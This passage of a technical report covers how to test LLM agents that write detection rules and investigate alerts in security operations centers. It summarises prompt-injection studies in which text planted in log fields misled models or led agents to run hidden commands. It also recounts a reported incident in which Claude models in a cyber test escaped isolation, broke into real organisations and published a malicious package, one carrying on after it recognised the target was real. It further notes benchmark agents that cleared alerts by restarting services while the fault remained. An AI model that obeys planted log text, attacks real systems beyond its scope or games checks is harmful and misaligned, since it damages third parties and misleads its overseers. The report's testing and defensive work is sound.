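The last two labels need different fixes. A false positive suggests that the agent got the logic wrong, whereas a benign trigger suggests that the logic is fine but the agent lacked some local fact, such as the name of the machine that scans the network for weaknesses. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the organisation, so its own analysts should do the labelling, preferably without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote the rule. Old tickets can speed up the labelling but shouldn't determine the labels, because most tickets exist because an earlier rule fired, and a hit without a ticket may be an attack that everyone missed.

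Finally, the team counts false alarms per day, including the worst day. This is the most useful measure of noise because it translates directly into analysts' time. If a broken application produces 40 alerts in one morning, an analyst may be able to close them together, but only if the platform groups them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules that don't throttle (hold back) repeated alerts cause significantly more work for SOC analysts. The replay should therefore apply the same throttling as the live platform.

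### Why the data must be newer than the agent's knowledge

Contamination can inflate replay results as well as benchmark scores. Finance researchers know the problem well from backtesting, the practice of testing trading strategies on past prices. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes two ways later information gets into a backtest. The model may have learned it in training, or the system may retrieve it from an outside document collection.

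In a security operations center (SOC), a model may have seen the answer to a test in its training data, or an agent may retrieve it during the replay. The model has probably never seen the company's private logs, but it may have read a security firm's public report on the campaign that hit the company in March. Retrieval is the bigger risk, because an agent usually has access to past tickets and existing rules. If analysts wrote a rule after the March attack and the agent finds it in the library, a replay over the March data measures how well the agent copies that rule.

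Instructing the agent to ignore later events doesn't reliably keep it from using them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, note that such instructions fail when the forbidden fact bears directly on the answer, which is when they matter. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), LLMs can't reliably judge whether something they know dates from before or after a given day, and date filters on search also let later material through because the dates attached to documents are unreliable. A vendor's stated training cutoff isn't a safe boundary either, since models have produced specific information about events after it.

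The simplest remedy is to use telemetry recorded after the model's release and after the last update to everything the agent can read. This may leave only a few weeks of data, perhaps with no confirmed incidents. A team could add an older period that contains incidents and compare the two. If the agent does much better on the old attacks than on new ones of similar difficulty, the team should suspect a leak.

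Enforcing the cutoff in software is safer than asking for it in the instructions. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), an evaluation of finance agents, uses programs to check the data and the backtest that each agent builds, and fails any run that used information from after the cutoff. Saju and Azim took a simpler precaution when they tested recommendations for closing security tickets. They let their system look up two years of past tickets but excluded the recent tickets in the test set from that history.

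Developers can cause leaks here too, as they can with benchmarks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) was not convinced by the low false-alarm rates that detection systems achieved in an earlier evaluation, because their developers had already worked with training data very similar to the test data. The same objection applies to any agent that revises its draft queries after trying them on recorded data, so the agent needs one period of data for practice and a later one for scoring.

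### Sublime Security's rule-writing agent

The most detailed published replay of an agent's rules comes from Sublime Security, which sells email protection. Its agent, ADÉ (Autonomous Detection Engineer), writes rules in the company's own query language to detect malicious emails. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compares ADÉ's rules with rules the company's experts wrote and maintained.

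For each comparison, the researchers removed one human-written rule from ADÉ's knowledge base. They gave ADÉ a malicious email that the rule would have caught, and ADÉ wrote its own rule. After labelling the relevant emails by hand, they ran both rules over about 45,000 emails that had reached Sublime for analysis over 14 days. They list 18 rules but give results for only 11, and don't explain what happened to the other seven. If ADÉ failed on some of those, the published results are too favourable.

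The accuracy score for each rule is

score = ½ × (TP / (TP + FP) + unique TP / (TP + FP))

where TP is the number of malicious emails the rule found, FP is the number of harmless emails it flagged, and unique TP is the number of malicious emails that no other rule in the company's collection found. The first fraction is precision. The second rewards a rule for adding something new. Neither contains the number of malicious emails that the rule missed, so the score ignores recall.

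For example, ADÉ's rule for fake voicemail notifications scored higher than the human rule even though it found far fewer malicious emails. ADÉ's rule flagged six emails, all of them malicious and five of them unique, so it scored ½ × (6/6 + 5/6) = 0.917. The human rule flagged 344 emails, of which 304 were malicious and 264 unique, so it scored ½ × (304/344 + 264/344) = 0.826.

| Target of the rule | Human rule: malicious / harmless | ADÉ's rule: malicious / harmless | Human score | ADÉ's score |
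|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone scam in a PDF | 756 / 9 | 31 / 0 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
| Script hidden in an attached email | 276 / 0 | 239 / 0 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 | 0.754 | 0.557 |
| Fake voicemail notification | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 | 0.826 | 0.917 |
| Coinbase impersonation | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 | 0.914 | 0.723 |
| All 11 rules added together | 3,345 / 66 | 740 / 16 | | |

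ADÉ scored higher than the human rule in five of the 11 comparisons, lower in five and the same in one, but its rules made only 22% as many correct detections overall. Even in the five comparisons where it scored higher, ADÉ found fewer malicious emails than the human rule. A good rule can also score lower because it overlaps with others. The human rule for mismatched reply addresses was right about 1,557 of 1,558 emails but scored only 0.754, because other rules had also found about half of them.

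The Coinbase comparison, which covers emails impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange, was the only one in which ADÉ's rule was broader than the human rule. ADÉ's rule caught 116 malicious emails and flagged 16 harmless ones, while the human rule caught 33 and flagged two. *Ruling the Unruly* found that rules matching general characteristics significantly increase analysts' workload, so the extra false alarms aren't surprising. Whether they are acceptable depends on what happens after a match. Sublime's rules normally send an email to a model or an analyst for review, and 16 false alarms in 14 days is little more than one a day. In return, ADÉ's rule caught 75 malicious emails that no other rule did, compared with 31 for the human rule. Many teams would choose ADÉ's rule despite its lower score (0.723 against 0.914), though they might well choose the human rule if each match automatically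 deleted an email.

A comparison like this can put an upper limit on the weaker rule's recall. If the 304 malicious emails were fake voicemail notifications, the data contained at least 304 of them, so ADÉ's rule had a recall of at most 2%. By the same reasoning, the human Coinbase rule had a recall of no more than 28%. The comparison doesn't limit the recall of the better rule in each pair, because nobody knows how many emails both rules missed.

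Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that ADÉ was at a disadvantage because it started from a single email, while the people who wrote the original rules had a large collection and were trying to catch a whole pattern of behaviour. In the company's own account of the study, Filar and Bertiger (2025) conclude that the human-written rules generally had higher recall and that ADÉ is good at closing specific gaps quickly. The figures support that, except in the Coinbase case.

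Two possible data leaks may have favoured ADÉ. Sublime publishes its rules, so the removed rule may have been in the underlying model's training data. ADÉ also searches historical emails while it writes rules, and Bertiger and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the test emails from those searches. The first leak probably had little effect, because a model that had memorised the human-written rules would have produced broader ones. The second could help explain why ten of the 11 rules produced no false alarms.

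### How base rates change precision

Two formulas are enough to work out how precision changes with the base rate. Let *p* be the share of items that are critical, *R* the recall, and *F* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of non-critical items that the system flags. Then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

accuracy = *pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

Saju and Azim's alert classifier takes a majority vote of three LLMs. It had an accuracy of 0.828 and a false-positive rate of 0.120. If 40% of the test entries were critical, these figures imply a recall of 0.75 and a precision of about 0.81.

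Saju and Azim report a lower recall, 0.708, and a precision of 0.795. Those two figures fit the false-positive rate and the 40% mix, but together they imply an accuracy of about 0.811, so the reported accuracy of 0.828 is probably wrong. This affects their conclusion, because GPT-4o-mini alone had an accuracy of 0.826. The vote would still have the lowest false-positive rate of the LLMs they tested, but it would no longer be the most accurate.

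The discrepancy in recall hardly changes the effect of the base rate. If one event in 1,000 is critical, precision falls to about 0.6% with either value. The table uses the reported recall of 0.708 and a million classified items.

| Share of critical items | Critical items | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400,000 | 283,200 | 72,000 | 80% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 7,080 | 118,800 | 5.6% |
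| 0.1% | 1,000 | 708 | 119,880 | 0.59% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 14 | 119,998 | 0.012% |

The last row uses the base rate from Axelsson's paper. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users whose computers produce a million audit records a day, and assumed two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, or 20 relevant records in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms falls to 58%, so recall makes much less difference than the false-positive rate. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are real, and by then, Axelsson writes, nobody will care when the alarm goes off. Saju and Azim's false-positive rate is 12,000 times the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson called for.

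That comparison is fair only if the classifier reads raw events. Saju and Azim describe their data as log entries but justify the 40% as a realistic mix of alerts. A rule has already flagged each alert as suspicious, so attacks should be far more common among alerts than among raw events.

Yang and colleagues examined about 116 million alerts from four years at the supercomputing centre and linked only 0.01% of them to true attacks. At least 27% were failed attempts and 49% were benign triggers. If "critical" means a true attack, the classifier's precision on such alerts would be about 0.06%, or about 69% if failed attempts also count. Both figures assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, which they may not. A team should therefore decide what unit it is counting and what "critical" means before it calculates anything. The relevant base rate is the one in raw logs for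 a query that searches them, and the share of accounts for a query that returns accounts.

Replay over complete data avoids most of this arithmetic, because the recording already has the right base rate and the team can count false alarms per day. But Sublime tested on emails that somebody had submitted for analysis, which probably include more attacks than ordinary mail, so ADÉ's 88% precision on Coinbase emails may not hold in a normal inbox. The rule raised 16 false alarms in 45,000 emails, or about one in 2,800. At that rate, a company that receives a million emails a day would get more than 350 false alarms a day from this one rule.

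Small sets of harmless data are even less informative. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) tested automatically generated rules for false alarms on 100 harmless log lines. A rule that flags none of them could still have a false-positive rate of almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level, which would produce nearly 30,000 false alarms per million harmless events.

### Attacks that nobody found

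A team can count a query's false alarms by checking the rows it returns. Missed attacks don't appear in those rows, so to count them the team would already need to know about all the attacks in the recording that the query is meant to find.

Without a complete list of attacks, a team can measure recall against the ones investigators confirmed, but this can rank two queries in the wrong order. Suppose attackers compromised ten accounts during the period and investigators found six of them. One query returns exactly those six, so its measured recall is 100% but its true recall is 60%. Another returns five of the six and three of the four that investigators missed, so its measured recall is 83% but its true recall is 80%. If the team uses old tickets as labels, it will also record those three discoveries as false alarms. Measuring against confirmed incidents favours queries that resemble the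 existing rules, because those rules helped to find the incidents.

Recorded alerts can miss a substantial number of attacks. Yang and colleagues had forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from the years their alerts covered, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of them. They knew about those four only because the SOC had discovered them another way. The 11 do not include any attack that every source missed.

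When the true labels are unknown, some researchers let several detectors vote on each item and treat the majority as correct. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) calls the result a "pretended" ground truth. It also describes a statistical method that estimates the unknown labels together with each detector's error rates. Both approaches work poorly when detectors make the same mistakes. For example, five queries that read only the sign-in table will all miss an attacker who gets in without signing in, so voting among them won't reveal the attack.

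The gap also distorts how people and agents improve their rules. When a rule is noisy, the quickest fix is an exclusion, a condition that stops the rule from firing in some harmless situation. False alarms drop at once, and if the exclusion also hides attacks, no metric gets worse. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of the exclusions that depend on a file path, 64.1% would let an attacker without special privileges escape detection by choosing the right filename.

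ADÉ also searches old emails, looks at the false alarms and adjusts its rule to remove them, and it can repeat this for several rounds before a person sees the result. A team that replays such a rule should run it a second time without its exclusions and look at the rows that reappear. Those rows show what each exclusion filters out, but they won't reveal attacks that are absent from the recording.

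### Planting known attacks

If a team can't find every attack in a recording, it can add some of its own. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a system that injects synthetic attacks into the data a security operations center (SOC) monitors and checks which ones the SOC detects. It generates the attacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The paper compares a SOC to LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, because both look for rare events of unknown size without a list of the events that occurred. LIGO's physicists have also injected artificial signals to test whether they would notice them.

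To plant attacks in a replay, a team carries them out on test machines, as in the CTI-REALM benchmark, and records the telemetry. It changes the names, addresses and times to match the replayed period and inserts the records among the real ones. Whoever runs the agent shouldn't know what the team planted or where. If the team plants 20 attacks and the agent's query finds 16, recall on the planted attacks is 80%. The team leaves the planted attacks out when it calculates precision, because they would raise the base rate.

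The choice of attacks matters more than their number. Twenty copies of the same noisy password-guessing attack would show only that the query can find that one pattern. A better set includes an attacker who makes three guesses a day, one who spreads the guesses over many network addresses, and one whose victim mistypes a password just after the break-in. The sign-in query from the start of this report would always miss the third attacker, and it would miss the first two if they stayed below ten failures a day for each account. The team should also plant attacks that fit the rule's exclusions, for example by giving a malicious program the excluded filename. Techniques that only one rule covers deserve priority, since no other rule will catch what that one misses. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that 84 of the 329 techniques in SigmaHQ had only one rule each.

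Tests on known attacks can reveal missed events that precision doesn't measure. *RulePilot* (2025) evaluates its agent, which writes rules for Splunk, by running the rules over 229,968 logs from 61 simulated attacks. For attacks that steal passwords and other credentials, precision was 100% and recall was 45%. A replay without known attacks would have shown no false alarms and given no sign that the rules missed more than half of the relevant events. Recall was only 21% for privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains more rights on a system. The paper attributes such failures to descriptions that only hinted at the behaviour the rule had to look for, such as one that described the steps of a technique without naming it.

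RulePilot's best results used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may well do better. But the reported results may also overstate its performance. RulePilot revises its rules after running them on logs in Splunk, and if those included the test logs, the reported recall is too high. All the logs came from a single Windows 10 machine, so its perfect precision is weak evidence of how precise its rules would be on the noisier logs of a company with thousands of machines and users.

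Planted attacks have a similar weakness. They can look artificial, as when a break-in that should leave traces in four tables appears in only one. This can make the attack too easy to find, or impossible to find for a query that correctly checks the other three. Most importantly, recall measured on planted attacks applies only to the techniques somebody thought to plant. A query that finds 19 of 20 planted attacks may not find 95% of real ones, because real attackers choose their methods partly to avoid the detections defenders are likely to have.

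## Trials in isolated copies of live systems

Replay tests one query at a time, but an agent chooses each query based on the last result, so one wrong answer can misdirect the whole investigation. For example, after the faulty sign-in query returned an empty result, an agent would never write the later queries that could have found the attacker. The agent also works under an account with certain permissions, uses capacity that the detection rules need, and may disable a user or restart a service. A team can observe all of this in an isolated copy of the live system, but not in replay.

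### Building the copy

The copy should hold about as much data as the live system, and the agent's account should have the same permissions in both. The passwords and keys must differ, because an agent that finds a working live password in the copy may use it. If the team replaces real names and addresses with invented ones to protect privacy, each name or address must have the same replacement in every table, or the agent won't be able to match a user's entries in the sign-in log with those in the email log.

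The team then plants faults or attacks for the agent to find. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose cloud failures, first restores a clean system and checks that it is healthy by sending a request all the way through it. It then introduces the fault and confirms from logs, measurements and connection tests that the fault took effect. If testers skip the health check, an agent may lose marks for correctly reporting some other fault.

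Other mistakes make a test too easy. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists several in earlier benchmarks for operations agents. Some tests use tools that produce only a symptom, such as dropped network traffic, so the only fix is to switch off the tool. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the program that causes the fault runs where the agent can find and disable it. An agent can also pass eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting services, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. *SREGym* hides the fault-causing program and scores repairs by the state of the system, not by its alerts. *InfraBench* (2026) adds that testers should check, after the agent has stopped, whether the repair lasted and whether neighbouring services still work.

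Testers can also spoil a copy by mixing up their data. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, runs two sets of tests that need different alerts. Mixing the alerts raises no error but makes both answer keys wrong, so Elastic's test software prints the alert counts and waits for a person to confirm them before it sends the first request.

Finally, the team needs a record of every query, its result and the agent's stated reasons. Without one, the team can't tell whether a wrong conclusion came from a bad query or a misread result. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that split fault diagnosis into four logged stages, so developers could find the stage that failed and rerun the work from there with a fix. Full results take up a lot of space, so the same review recommends storing identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) with pointers to the complete content.

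### Tests of security investigations

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested a short investigation of a single vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour". An LLM received the alert and a summary of half an hour of web server logs. It chose up to four ready-made queries, could write one SQL query of its own, and picked keywords to search for in the text logs. Further calls to the same model summarised the findings and either gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for one more round. One set of logs covered an attack that included password guessing, and the other came from a quiet period on the same server. Each of four small models investigated each set 100 times.

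| Model | Attack logs: "malicious" | Quiet logs: "benign" | Quiet logs: "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 85% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 52% | 48% |

The queries clearly helped. When the models had only the alert and the summary, none of the 400 runs on the attack logs ended in the right verdict. But GPT-5-mini, the best model on the attack logs, was the least useful on the quiet ones. It never cleared a harmless alert, so an analyst would have had to look at every one. Since nearly all of a SOC's alerts come from something other than a successful attack, such an agent would save little work. Because the 100 repetitions all used the same attack, they show only how much each model's randomness affects the verdict.

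Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built a broader test, *ExCyTIn-Bench*. They carried out eight multi-stage attacks, modelled on real ones, against a fictional company in Microsoft's Azure cloud and collected 57 tables of logs. Each of the test's 589 questions starts from an alert and asks for something connected to another alert, such as the identifier of a compromised account. The agent doesn't get the schema, so it has to explore the tables first, and it may take up to 25 steps.

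A right answer scores 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains something from an earlier step of the reference solution, with 0.4 for the step just before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. Because the average includes partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5 answered at most 60.6% of the questions correctly. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

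An experiment with the older GPT-4o shows how much the contents of the copy affect the score:

| What GPT-4o could search | Logs from one attack | All 44 days of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |

The questions come from the alert tables, so the model scored highest when it could search only those tables. It scored less than half as high when it could search only raw logs, which are all that an attack leaves if no rule has detected it. A team that wants an agent to find such attacks should remove the matching alerts from the copy before the test.

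Wu and colleagues also let agents retry. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.354 in a single attempt and 0.563 with up to three attempts. The second figure doesn't apply to live work, because the test software used the answer key to determine whether another attempt was needed.

Elastic's tests check the steps a model takes as well as its answer. The company planted traces of one intrusion in a running installation of its product and gave more than two dozen models the same 21 requests. These range from explaining an alert to a chain of tasks in which the model must check a suspicious file with an outside malware service, find out who is on call, open a case and create a chat channel for the response. A model that gives a plausible verdict on the file without calling the malware service can score at most six out of ten. When the task is to create an automated workflow, the test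 software runs it to see whether it works. Elastic counts crashes and timeouts separately so that a model's average score doesn't hide them.

Elastic is a vendor reporting tests of its own product, and its main finding is that the ranking of models changes from task to task. One request includes an instruction not to escalate harmless activity, but the planted intrusion is always real, so an agent that escalates everything would pass. A team that copies the design should add a harmless version of each incident. It might also give an unsupported verdict zero points instead of six out of ten, because the agent never checked its answer.

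### Tests of operations agents

Operations agents look for the cause of a failure and then try to repair it, so their tests can include changes to the system. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) sorts existing benchmarks into those that use frozen telemetry, those that present a recorded incident through simulated tools, and those that let the agent change a running system. AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, belongs to the last group. *RIVA* (2026) explains that AIOpsLab sets up a cloud application, introduces faults, generates user traffic and exports the telemetry. According to *AOI* (2026), AIOpsLab has 86 scenarios, but the agent only has to detect or locate a fault in 60 of them and must make a repair in 13.

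SREGym, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues, has 90 problems on running systems for the agent to diagnose and repair. The agent can query measurements, logs and records of individual requests, and run commands that change the system. In half of the tests, the researchers added background disturbances, such as a service that crashes and recovers by itself. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent got both the diagnosis and the repair right. The last two columns are for runs without disturbances.

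| Agent | All problems, quiet | All problems, with disturbances | Problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 60.7% | 53.7% | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Stratus (Sonnet 4.6) | 54.8% | 39.6% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 53.3% | 45.9% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | 27.4% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 10.3% |

A team that tested these agents only on the older problems would greatly overestimate them. The new failures include faulty disks and overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. When a disk produced read errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never looked at the disk. The disturbances tended to make all the agents pursue the first plausible anomaly, and some dismissed evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit their explanation.

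The last column covers only 13 problems, so chance has a large effect on its scores. Claude Code's score on those problems rose from 28.2% to 48.7% with disturbances, and it's hard to see why a noisier system would make them easier.

Even after a wrong diagnosis, agents repaired the failure in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the disturbances. Sometimes a standard remedy such as a restart worked by chance, and sometimes the agent noticed that the problem persisted and tried something else. This may be acceptable when the remedy is a restart, but success of this kind is a poor reason to let an agent disable accounts, because each wrong attempt locks out a real person.

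Most of these tests also cover one incident at a time and then start over. *SRE-Marathon* keeps the system running while faults overlap, including defects introduced by new software versions. This is closer to normal operations, where an earlier repair may cause a later failure.

### Testing permissions

Testers can first check permissions without the model by signing in to the copy with the agent's account and trying everything the agent must not do, such as deleting a table, shortening the time the store keeps its logs or reading the payroll database. The store should block every attempt. Testers can then give the agent tasks that could lead it to attempt forbidden actions, such as freeing up space on a store that is nearly full.

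Enforcing permissions in the data store is safer than checking the text of the query, because an account without permission to delete can't delete anything, however the agent words the query. Eilertsen and colleagues allowed only a single `SELECT` statement on one table and rejected queries with unsafe keywords. Such a filter is worth having, but its writer has to anticipate every dangerous statement.

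For agents that do need to change something, *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) places a program between the agent and the network. The agent can read one store of telemetry, with limits on the number of queries and the records per query. To block a network address, it must submit a report in a fixed format that requests an action from an approved list. The program carries out the action only if the report passes these checks.

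The researchers ran 18 complete simulated attacks. The agent blocked the attacker in 13 of them, between 26 and 76 seconds after it received its instructions. In four runs the program rejected the agent's report because of its format, and in one the agent decided there was no attack. All five failures ended with seven infected machines and four stolen files. The restrictions prevented a badly specified action but also let a real attack continue, and a team has to count both outcomes.

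The runs left much of the safety mechanism untested. No agent asked for an action outside the approved list or used up its queries, so neither limit was triggered. Another check, that the target appears in the telemetry the agent has read, was applied only after each run. Every block hit the attacker's own address and port, but all 18 runs contained an attack, so they can't show how often the agent would block a legitimate service. In one trial, for example, the attacker's traffic and the company's own monitoring used the same network address and differed only in the port, so blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring.

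### Load and cost

A query plan is the list of steps a data store will take to answer a query, including which tables it will read and how it will match rows between them. If a user puts `EXPLAIN` in front of a query, many SQL databases print the plan and an estimate of the work involved without running the query. In the PostgreSQL database, `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` does run the query, so a tester who uses it on a deletion will delete the rows.

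A team can reject queries with high estimated resource use before they run, but the estimates have to come from a database of realistic size. On a small copy, every estimate is low. The database may also choose a different plan there, because reading a small table from start to finish is often faster than using an index.

The running time of some queries also grows much faster than the data. For example, an agent might write a sign-in query that pairs every failure with every success for the same account. A service account with 100 failures and 100 successes in the test store produces 10,000 pairs, which takes no noticeable time. If the live store has 100,000 of each, a thousand times as many, the query produces ten billion pairs, a million times as many. Benchmarks rarely reveal this, and CTI-REALM, for example, doesn't reproduce the data volume of a SOC. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*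 (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) makes the general point that a simulator or recorded trace only stands in for the live environment, so an action that scores well in a test may use more resources when deployed.

Query limits contain the damage in different ways. A time limit stops a query that has run too long. A limit on the period searched reduces the amount of data the store has to read. A row limit often reduces only the number of rows returned. Eilertsen and colleagues capped every query at five rows, but the store still has to read an entire unsorted log to find its five earliest events. Their queries put little load on the store because they also covered a fixed time window.

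Row limits can also cause silent errors. If a query matches 4,000 accounts and the store returns only the first 1,000, an agent may report 1,000 as the total. In one of the trials by Barbieri and colleagues, the agent handled the cap well by grouping the connections by program, address and port instead of listing each one. Testers should use the live system's limits in the copy and include questions whose full answer exceeds them.

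The number of queries matters as much as the load each one creates. Before first attempting a repair, the agents that Clark and colleagues tested ran 19 to 28 read-only commands. Twenty agents working on 20 alerts would therefore send about 400 to 560 requests within a few minutes. A useful load test runs the usual detection rules on the copy, starts as many investigations as the team expects on a bad day, and measures how late the rules run. The team should also add up the model charges. On a quiet system, Codex used about 1.98 million tokens (the pieces of words by which AI companies charge) per problem, while Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 used 0.81 million because it filters the telemetry before the model reads it.

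### Hostile text in telemetry

Attackers can write some of the text that an agent reads. A web server's log records the requested URL and the browser name sent with each request, and the sender can put any words in either, or in the username of a failed sign-in. An LLM receives this text together with its instructions and may follow it, a problem known as prompt injection.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often hostile text in log entries misleads a language model. They generated 200 log entries for each condition, 120 of them malicious, and added hostile text to one field of every malicious entry. They tested four kinds of hostile text and four levels of defence. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The hostile text counted as successful if, for example, the model called a malicious entry benign,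 left the attack out of its summary or advised doing nothing.

Plain orders to ignore the instructions almost always failed, and text disguised as code never worked. The other two kinds were text that claimed to come from someone in authority and text that imitated the format of the log or of an earlier verdict:

| Task | Hostile text | No defence | Fields marked as data | Marked, with keyword filter | Marked, with fixed choice of outputs |
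|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated format | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Imitated format | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend | Imitated format | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Pandey and Bhujang report that the average success rate across all four kinds of attack fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with a fixed choice of outputs. Those averages include two kinds that rarely worked, which a competent attacker would avoid. For the other two, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%. Summaries need particular care because successful attacks on them are hard to spot. The model usually left out the attack or played it down instead of explicitly calling the entry benign.

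GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may resist better, but a team shouldn't assume so without a test. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published results. It predicted that, without a defence, plain orders would succeed 92% of the time in labelling, but the rate with the real model was zero.

An agent that can run commands can do more harm than one that only writes summaries. *LogJack* (2026) tested whether agents that debug cloud systems would run commands hidden in the logs. It counted a success only when the first dangerous command an agent issued matched the hidden one exactly, and it included ten harmless texts to measure how often agents issue dangerous commands without a hidden one to follow. Results depended heavily on the set-up. In the condition that *LogJack* calls passive, Llama 3.3 70B still ran the hidden command in 30% of trials, while the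 other models almost never did. Elsewhere in the tests, Devstral 2 123B ran, in all five trials, a hidden command that changed access permissions. Its stated reason was that the logs documented the solution.

Operations agents are vulnerable to false measurements as well as false instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an experiment in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry, which led agents to compromise the systems they managed. A filter that accounted for the telemetry's structure blocked these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. The keyword filter in Pandey and Bhujang's study was much less effective, so a team should test the filter it plans to use on hostile text that the filter's developers haven't seen.

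In the copy, testers can plant instructions in a log to do something harmless but easy to detect, such as querying an otherwise unused table. If that query appears in the record, the agent has followed the planted instructions.

### Checking the isolation

These trials are safe only if the copy really is isolated, and the companies that build the models have got this wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were told to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

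In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted passwords and keys, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It had recognised that the target was real and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

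The earliest of the three incidents took place in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic started its review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

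Normally, query-writing agents aren't told to attack anything, as these models were, so the rate of six in 141,006 won't apply to them. But a series of trials without incident, like a perfect benchmark score, proves little. Even at that rate, a team that ran 500 trials would have only about a 2% chance of seeing an agent get out.

The team therefore has to test the isolation directly. Before each series of trials, someone should try to get out of the copy by every route the agent might use, and confirm that every attempt fails: websites, name lookups, package registries, email, the cloud provider's control system and the addresses of the live system. Anthropic says that carefully checking all internet routes beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. A check for open routes would have missed the flaw that OpenAI's models used, because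 nobody knew about it. To guard against unknown flaws, the team needs to monitor traffic from outside the copy, on equipment the agent can't change, and be able to cut the connection at once.

A copy's connections to outside services are easy to overlook. Elastic deliberately lets its agents create real chat channels and query a real malware service, and its software archives the channels afterwards. If a SOC left its copy connected to the real on-call system, an invented intrusion could wake an engineer at night. A SOC should replace each outside service with a stand-in that records the request and returns a plausible reply.

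Claude models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because they had been told that nothing real was within reach. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the access. A team can give the agent the same list of permitted systems in the copy and on the live system, and avoid telling it that its actions have no consequences. This also makes the trial better evidence, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it wouldn't take in real work.

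## Shadow mode: running on live data without acting

In shadow mode, the agent receives the same live alerts and requests as the team. The team only records the agent's output, and analysts handle the cases as usual. The agent has to cope with recent changes, such as a field renamed last night or a new application flooding the sign-in log. An isolated copy, by contrast, contains only the faults and attacks that testers put there, and its data ends on the day they built it.

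*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, places shadow mode between trials in a test system and a canary release, in which a team applies a change to a small part of the live system first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. Replay also uses real telemetry, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it is done with hindsight. In shadow mode, even the testers don't yet know the right answers.

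### Three designs

People use the term "shadow mode" for three arrangements, which differ in whether the agent's queries run and where.

| Design | What it reveals | Load on the live store | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes queries that nobody runs | Whether its first query suits today's requests and schema | None | The model reads the alert or request |
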